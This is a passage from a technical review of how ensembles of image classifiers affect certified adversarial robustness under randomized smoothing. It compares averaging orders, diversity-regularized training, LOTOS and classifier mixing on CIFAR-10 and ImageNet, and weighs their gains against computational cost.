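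The largest member gap is a demanding standard because the best member changes from image to image. If a system used the most confident member for each image, that member's certificate would not cover the whole system, because a perturbation might change which member is used. In practice, the alternative to the ensemble is one member chosen in advance. The ensemble's average gap was up to 4% smaller than that member's, and the two were equal to two decimal places at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10. The ensemble had the larger gap on 35.5% to 47.6% of images.

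An ensemble's average gap can fall below its members' average only because the members disagree on some images. When they all predict the same class, the ensemble's gap is at least the average of theirs. In one CIFAR-10 example, the members were divided between horse and deer. Their gaps averaged 0.19 and the smallest was 0.09, but the ensemble's was 0.007. For one ImageNet photograph, three members chose three different wrong classes with gaps of at least 0.21, and the ensemble's gap was 0.008.

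Petrov and colleagues note that people would also find these images confusing, and suggest that the ensemble's fragility may be a sign of better calibration. But Wu and Gales found that averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, so averaging improves calibration only if the members are overconfident.

These results come from only one set of networks per noise level. Even for those networks, no gains in 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and seven gains in 500 with a rate between about 0.6% and 2.9%. The same ensembles might also have looked better if measured by signed margin or certified accuracy, because averaging cannot reduce the signed margin below the members' average.

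### Certified accuracy and the order of averaging

Yang, Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy for plain averages of three networks. Some of the networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, and others on noisy images that an attack had also altered. The table gives the percentages at five radii.

| Dataset and training | Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
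| CIFAR-10, noise | One network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | Average of three | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | One network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | Average of three | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet, noise | One network | 57.2 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet, noise | Average of three | 58.2 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 31.2 | 21.6 |

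They describe such improvements as usually below 2%, and Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, likewise call the gains from classical weighted ensembles limited at larger perturbations. Both descriptions fit the ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 the gains reach about 6 points for networks trained only on noise. Networks that also trained on attacked images gain less, at most 3.4 points in the table. These networks were the more robust ones at radii of 0.5 and above, which agrees with the prediction that robust members gain less.

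Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which helps explain why these results look better than the average gaps. The researchers also used the opposite order, combining the networks' scores for each noisy copy before counting votes. Horváth and colleagues average logits the same way.

Yang, Li and colleagues show that the order of averaging over members and over noise matters only because each noisy copy counts as a whole vote for one class. If the scores stayed as probabilities throughout, either order would give the same result. Suppose two of three members choose the correct class for a noisy copy. That class receives two thirds of a vote if the members' votes are counted separately, but a whole vote if their majority choice is taken first. An ensemble that averages its members before smoothing can therefore have a larger gap than the bound based on its members' smoothed gaps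 allows.

The geometric limit still applies in both cases, because the bound on M for smoothed classifiers also holds for an ensemble that has already combined its members' scores.

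## When combining models does improve certified robustness

Petrov and colleagues proved their bounds for ensembles that average separately smoothed members. Combining the members before counting votes, or training them together so that they have different weaknesses, can add several percentage points of certified accuracy. Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one instead aims to regain accuracy while giving up only part of the certificate.

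### Averaging before counting votes

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth and colleagues average the ensemble members' logits for each noisy copy of an image, and the class with the highest average gets one vote. The standard certificate for randomized smoothing works for any classifier, so it applies to the ensemble without a new proof.

Suppose there are two classes, and each of three members classifies 80% of the noisy copies correctly. Smoothing each member and then averaging gives the correct class a share of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6. If we instead take the members' majority vote on each copy, and their errors are independent, the correct class wins 89.6% of the copies and the gap is 0.79. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.42 to 0.63. The bound on the gap constant depends only on σ, so voting increases the gap without weakening the smoothness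 guarantee.

Real members make many of the same errors, so the gain is smaller. Horváth and colleagues calculate it from the top class's lead over one rival, in logits:

1. For a single network, the lead has an average value m and a variance v. Part of the variance comes from random choices in training, and part from the noise added to the image.
2. Averaging k networks of the same kind leaves m unchanged.
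3. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances of size v and k(k − 1) covariances of size ζv, divided by k². Here ζ is the correlation between two members' leads.
4. The variance is therefore v·(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, which falls towards ζv as k grows.

The training part and the noise part have separate correlations, but both follow this formula. If there are two classes and the lead is normally distributed under the noise, the vote share is Φ(m/√v) and the certified radius is σ·m/√v. The table shows the result for m = 1, v = 1 and ζ = 0.5.

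| Members | Variance | Vote share | Vote gap | Radius divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.41 |

Averaging helps only if the members are right on average. If m is −0.5 instead, averaging ten members reduces the correct class's share from 0.31 to 0.25, which widens the prediction gap but lowers the signed margin.

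Drawing more noisy copies cannot replace adding members to the ensemble, because it only makes the estimate of the vote share more precise. Horváth and colleagues fitted their model to the outputs of 50 small networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In that model, combining all 50 networks increased the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for one network increased it by 28%.

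They then compared ensembles with single networks on 500 test images from each dataset. The ensembles combined ten ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and three ResNet-50 networks at σ = 1 for ImageNet. Consistency training penalises a network for changing its output between noisy copies of the same image. The average radius counts each error as a radius of zero.

| Dataset and training | Average radius, one network | Average radius, ensemble | Increase | Certified at radius 1, one network (%) | Certified at radius 1, ensemble (%) |
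|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet, noise | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% | 33.8 | 34.0 |

Combining models does improve certified robustness, but the gains shrink as the individual models become more robust, as Petrov and colleagues predicted for the other order of averaging. This is probably because the better training methods already make each network steadier under noise, which leaves less variance to remove.

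### Gradients that partly cancel

When the members' leads are nearly linear around an image, the reduction in variance from averaging is the same effect as their gradients partly cancelling. Noise changes each lead by the dot product of its gradient with the noise, so the variance is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If two members' gradients have equal length, the correlation ζ between the members is the cosine of the angle θ between those gradients, and the variance formula gives a factor of (1 + cos θ)/2. Averaging reduces the squared slope by the same factor in the formula from Yang, Li and colleagues.

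Yang, Li and colleagues extend their analysis to class scores that are not linear. They call a classifier β-smooth if the gradient of each class score changes by at most β per unit of distance. This limits the curvature of the scores but not their slope, so a linear classifier has β = 0 however steep its scores are.

Let g be the ensemble's average lead over a rival at an image, and let G be the length of the average gradient of that lead. Moving a distance r can reduce the lead by G·r through the slope and by at most another β·r² through the curvature, since each of the two scores can bend by β·r²/2. This gives two conditions, which must hold for every rival:

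- The ensemble is robust within r if G ≤ g/r − βr.
- If the ensemble is robust within r, then G ≤ g/r + βr.

Suppose two members both lead by 0.6, their gradients have length 1, and β = 0.2. If the gradients are parallel, G is 1 and the sufficient condition guarantees a radius of 0.54. If they are at right angles, G is 0.71 and the guaranteed radius is 0.71.

Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are both sufficient and necessary for a robust ensemble. The inequalities don't fully support this, because they leave some cases undecided unless β is zero. Diversity is also not strictly necessary, because G is small when every member has a small gradient, even if the gradients all point in the same direction.

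The conditions are also too weak to certify large radii directly. Averaging probabilities under Gaussian noise makes them β-smooth with β = 2/σ². The lead cannot exceed 1, so the sufficient condition cannot certify a radius above about 0.71σ. The paper therefore uses the conditions to design a training method and certifies the finished ensemble by randomized smoothing.

### Training members to be different

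Diversity-Regularized Training adds two penalties to the usual loss. It applies them to each pair of ensemble members that both classify a noisy training image correctly.

Each member's lead is its output for the correct class minus its output for the runner-up. The gradient penalty is the length of the sum of the gradients of the two members' leads. If both gradients have length 1, the penalty is 2 when they point the same way, 1.41 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Training can reduce this penalty by turning the gradients apart or by shortening them. The margin penalty is minus the sum of the two leads, so larger leads reduce it.

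On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 21.9% for one network trained on noisy and attacked images, 24.2% for a plain average of three, and 30.3% for three trained with the penalties. The table shows how many percentage points higher certified accuracy was with the penalties than with the plain average at each radius.

| Dataset and training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
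| CIFAR-10, noise | +0.7 | +4.3 | +5.0 | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and attacks | +0.8 | +2.4 | +3.3 | +6.1 | +4.3 |
| ImageNet, noise | −6.0 | −0.4 | +3.2 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| ImageNet, noise and attacks | −5.4 | −3.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +2.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalties help at every radius. On ImageNet, they reduce accuracy on clean images by 5 to 6 points and give modest gains at large radii, so they shift robustness from some images to others as well as adding to it.

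In separate tests, both penalties helped, and the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii. But the gradient penalty can also make each member less steep, and the margin penalty widens each member's own gap, so some of the improvement may come from better members rather than from cancellation.

Better training can achieve much of this with a single network. In the same comparison, one CIFAR-10 network trained with MACER, a method that directly rewards large certified radii, reached 23.4% at a radius of 1.5, almost as much as the plain average of three networks trained on attacked images. One network trained with CAT-RS, a later method that Sun and colleagues tested, certified 38.5% at a radius of 1, compared with 39.5% for the best penalised ensemble.

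Networks trained with the penalties on noise alone took about half as long to train as networks that also needed attacked images. Three of them combined certified 24.9% of images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 21.9% for the single network trained on attacked images. Their accuracy on clean images was 81.5%, compared with 68.9% for the single network.

Yang, Li and colleagues also tried using only the most confident member for each noisy copy. A certificate for that member alone would not account for switching between members, but a certificate obtained by smoothing the whole system does. The results were almost the same as for averaging, with 30.4% certified at a radius of 1.5.

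### Smooth members tend to fail together

Making every model in an ensemble smoother can reduce the benefit of combining them. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) measured how often an attack that fools one network also fools another, counting only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack. Lowering each layer's Lipschitz constant made individual networks more robust, but attacks transferred between them more often.

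They suggest that limiting the layers leaves fewer ways to fit the data, so the networks become more alike. To support this, they prove that the difference between two networks' average losses on attacked images is at most 2Lε plus the difference on clean images, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the losses and ε is the size of the attack. But this bound also shrinks if both networks resist the attack, so it does not prove that attacks transfer more often. The selection of images could explain part of the increase, because an attack can fool a smooth network mainly on images close to its decision boundary, and those images may be hard for any network.

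Their remedy, LOTOS, makes corresponding layers of two members respond to different directions. Each layer stretches some input directions more than others. During training, LOTOS finds the direction that one member's layer stretches most, passes it through the other member's layer, and penalises the output if it is longer than a set threshold. It repeats this with the members swapped. A perturbation that strongly affects one member should therefore affect the other less.

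For convolutional layers, using only the most-stretched direction works nearly as well as using several. Raising the number of directions from 1 to 15 changed the transfer rate by less than a percentage point. Applying the penalty only to the first layer was also nearly as effective, which means the method needs little compute and the ensemble's members can have different architectures.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 ensembles classified correctly under attacks prepared on separate networks.

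| Members | Ordinary training | Each layer limited to a constant of 1 | Limited layers with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 26.2 | – |
| 3 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| 9 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

Without LOTOS, an ensemble of nine smooth models was only 1.3 points better than a single one. Going from three models to nine with LOTOS added 12.9 points, even though the individual models were slightly less robust than those with limited layers alone.

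The gain was smaller in another comparison, where the attacks were generated using a mixture of ordinary and Lipschitz-limited networks. Three-member ensembles reached 35.2% accuracy under attack with Lipschitz-limited layers and 36.3% with LOTOS, while clean accuracy stayed near 95%. None of the networks used to generate the attacks was trained with LOTOS, so an attacker who used LOTOS too might do better. Combining LOTOS with TRS, an earlier method for diversifying members, raised accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 41.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.7%.

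These figures are not certified accuracies, because a stronger attack could lower them. Proving a guarantee would require a bound on the slope of the averaged scores that accounts for the cancellation. The experiments do identify a drawback of smoothness that the prediction gap does not measure, because two networks can have large gaps and still fail on the same perturbations.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

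In the mixtures that Bai and colleagues studied, the robust network has weight α, and its gap must stay above (1 − α)/α. A gap of g therefore requires α > 1/(1 + g), so the weight must exceed about 0.57 for a gap of 0.76 and about 0.68 for a gap of 0.46.

These are the average gaps that Petrov and colleagues measured at the lowest and highest noise levels. The next table gives the certified radius that an image with the average gap would have if the smoothed networks served as the robust member. The radius is (g − (1 − α)/α) divided by the bound on the gap constant.

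| σ | Average gap | Lowest weight | Radius alone | α = 0.8 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.12 | None |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.04 | None |

The smoothest network has the largest radius by itself but the smallest at α = 0.7, because its gap is just above the required 0.43.

Mixing improves accuracy if the robust network is less confident when it is wrong. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a robust network trained on attacked images. The robust network's average gap was 0.768 on attacked images it classified correctly and 0.434 on clean images it got wrong. The accurate network's average gap was 0.982 on clean images it classified correctly.

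These averages suggest a useful range for α, the robust network's weight. It must be above 1/(1 + 0.768) ≈ 0.57 to resist the attack. It must be below 0.982/(0.982 + 0.434) ≈ 0.69 for the accurate network to correct a typical mistake on a clean image, where the two networks favour different classes from the same pair. In the experiments, accuracy under attack rose from near zero to more than 30% when α was around 0.5, which is consistent with the lower limit. The robust network alone reached 44%.

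Lowering a smooth network's temperature before mixing widens its gaps without moving its decision boundary, but it also widens the gaps on its mistakes. If the robust network put all its probability on one class, giving it any weight above 1/2 would make the mixture copy its predictions, including the wrong ones. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on how the gaps differ between right and wrong predictions, not only on their size.

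Small gaps also mattered in a certified test by Bai and colleagues. They mixed a CIFAR-10 network that was 97.25% accurate with a smoothed one, and chose α so that the mixture's clean accuracy matched that of a single network smoothed with less noise. With Lipschitz certificates, the mixture certified more images than the single network at large radii and fewer at small radii. But the single network certified more images when it used the stronger certificate for randomized smoothing. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed networks often remain correct under large perturbations, but with too little confidence for mixing.

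The mixture can't certify an image that the robust member misclassifies, even when the mixture classifies it correctly. Under the same kind of Lipschitz certificate, its certified accuracy at any positive radius is therefore no higher than the robust member's. The benefit of mixing is higher clean accuracy without retraining either network.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues train a third network to choose α for each image. On CIFAR-100, the resulting system was 85.21% accurate on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any model then listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. An attacker can also try to manipulate the third network, so a certificate requires a fixed lower limit on α.

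### Recent certified ensembles

Researchers have continued to study both the theory and the training of smoothed ensembles. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies majority votes using PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of classifiers drawn at random from a learned distribution.

In CEAR, Sadig and colleagues train five ensemble members with different amounts of noise, between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for a base level σ. Each member learns from the probabilities of teacher networks, softened with a different temperature. One version then weights each member's probabilities by that member's certified accuracy on validation images, and the standard smoothing certificate applies to the combined classifier.

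The next table compares this version with two baselines from the same paper: a single network and an earlier weighted ensemble called SWEEN. The last column gives the results Sun and colleagues reported for a single network trained with Gaussian noise. All figures are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| σ | Radius | One network | SWEEN | CEAR | One network, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
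| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37 | 46 | 49 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 28 | 34 | 36 | 34.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 18.2 |

Within the paper, the ensemble is clearly better than a single network, and its relative advantage is largest at the highest noise level. But the single networks that Sun and colleagues report are about as good as the ensemble, and sometimes better. The large gains may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline, so they are poor evidence that ensembling helps more when the members are smoother.

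Varying the training noise across members seemed to help at large radii. At σ = 1 and a radius of 1.25, the weighted ensemble certified 12% when all members trained with the same noise and 18% when the noise varied. In the varied ensemble, some members trained with more noise than the certificate uses. That might help even a single network, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of diversity.

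### How the gains fit the averaging bounds

These results are consistent with the bounds of Petrov and colleagues, which do not cover ensembles whose members classify each noisy copy of an input together. The bounds also do not account for members' gradients pointing in different directions.

The geometric limit still applies, but it leaves room for ensembles to improve the boundary. It allows a certified radius of at least 1 on almost all CIFAR-10 training images, while the best ensemble of Yang, Li and colleagues certifies only 39.5% of test images at that radius. Part of each network's boundary depends on randomness in its training, and averaging networks reduces that part.

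### The cost compared with one larger model

Randomized smoothing already takes a lot of computation, and an ensemble multiplies it. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. An ensemble of three networks of the same size would take about three times as long. Sadig and colleagues report 33 seconds for one network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 162 seconds for their five-member ensemble.

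Several small networks can have higher certified robustness than one large network, even with fewer parameters in total. Horváth and colleagues found that three ResNet-20s, with 47% of the parameters of one ResNet-110, had a larger average certified radius when both were trained on noise. With consistency training, it took five ResNet-20s, with 79% of the parameters, to do this. Ensembles of three to five networks achieved most of the available improvement.

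Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage with a different certificate. They combined small CIFAR-10 models, 10 megabytes in total, using optimised weights, and got lower certified error than a single 40-megabyte network from earlier work. When five models shared an architecture and were about equally robust, the best weights were nearly equal and optimising them added little.

Horváth and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for certification in two ways. If a user needs to certify only a chosen radius, their procedure starts with 100 noisy copies and takes more, up to 120,000, only if the result is unclear. It adjusts the confidence level to account for the repeated tests. The procedure can also stop evaluating members once the first few agree on a copy's class. With ten ResNet-110 networks, stopping when the first two agreed kept 81% of the gain in average radius and made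 certification 3.25 times faster.

Together, the two methods made a ten-member ensemble 67 times faster to certify at a radius of 0.25, and faster than one network certified in the standard way. But staged sampling also makes a single network about 35 times faster to certify. Compared with that faster single network, the ensemble still takes about five times as long, and it certifies 70.4% of images instead of 66.0%. *RRISE* proposes a different way to reduce computation: train a network to predict the distribution of votes, and calibrate its predictions so that they give certified radii with high probability.

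With consistency training, one smoothed ResNet-50 certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, and an ensemble of three certified 37.2%. Lipschitz-limited networks need no sampling, but even the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt from Hu and colleagues certified only 22.4% at this radius. Most of the ensemble's advantage over LipNeXt therefore comes from randomized smoothing, and only about 2 points come from combining models. LipNeXt had a higher clean accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 43.2% for the single smoothed network and 44.6% for the ensemble. Using three smoothed networks instead of one also increases the number of network evaluations per image from about 100,000 to 300,000, while LipNeXt needs one.
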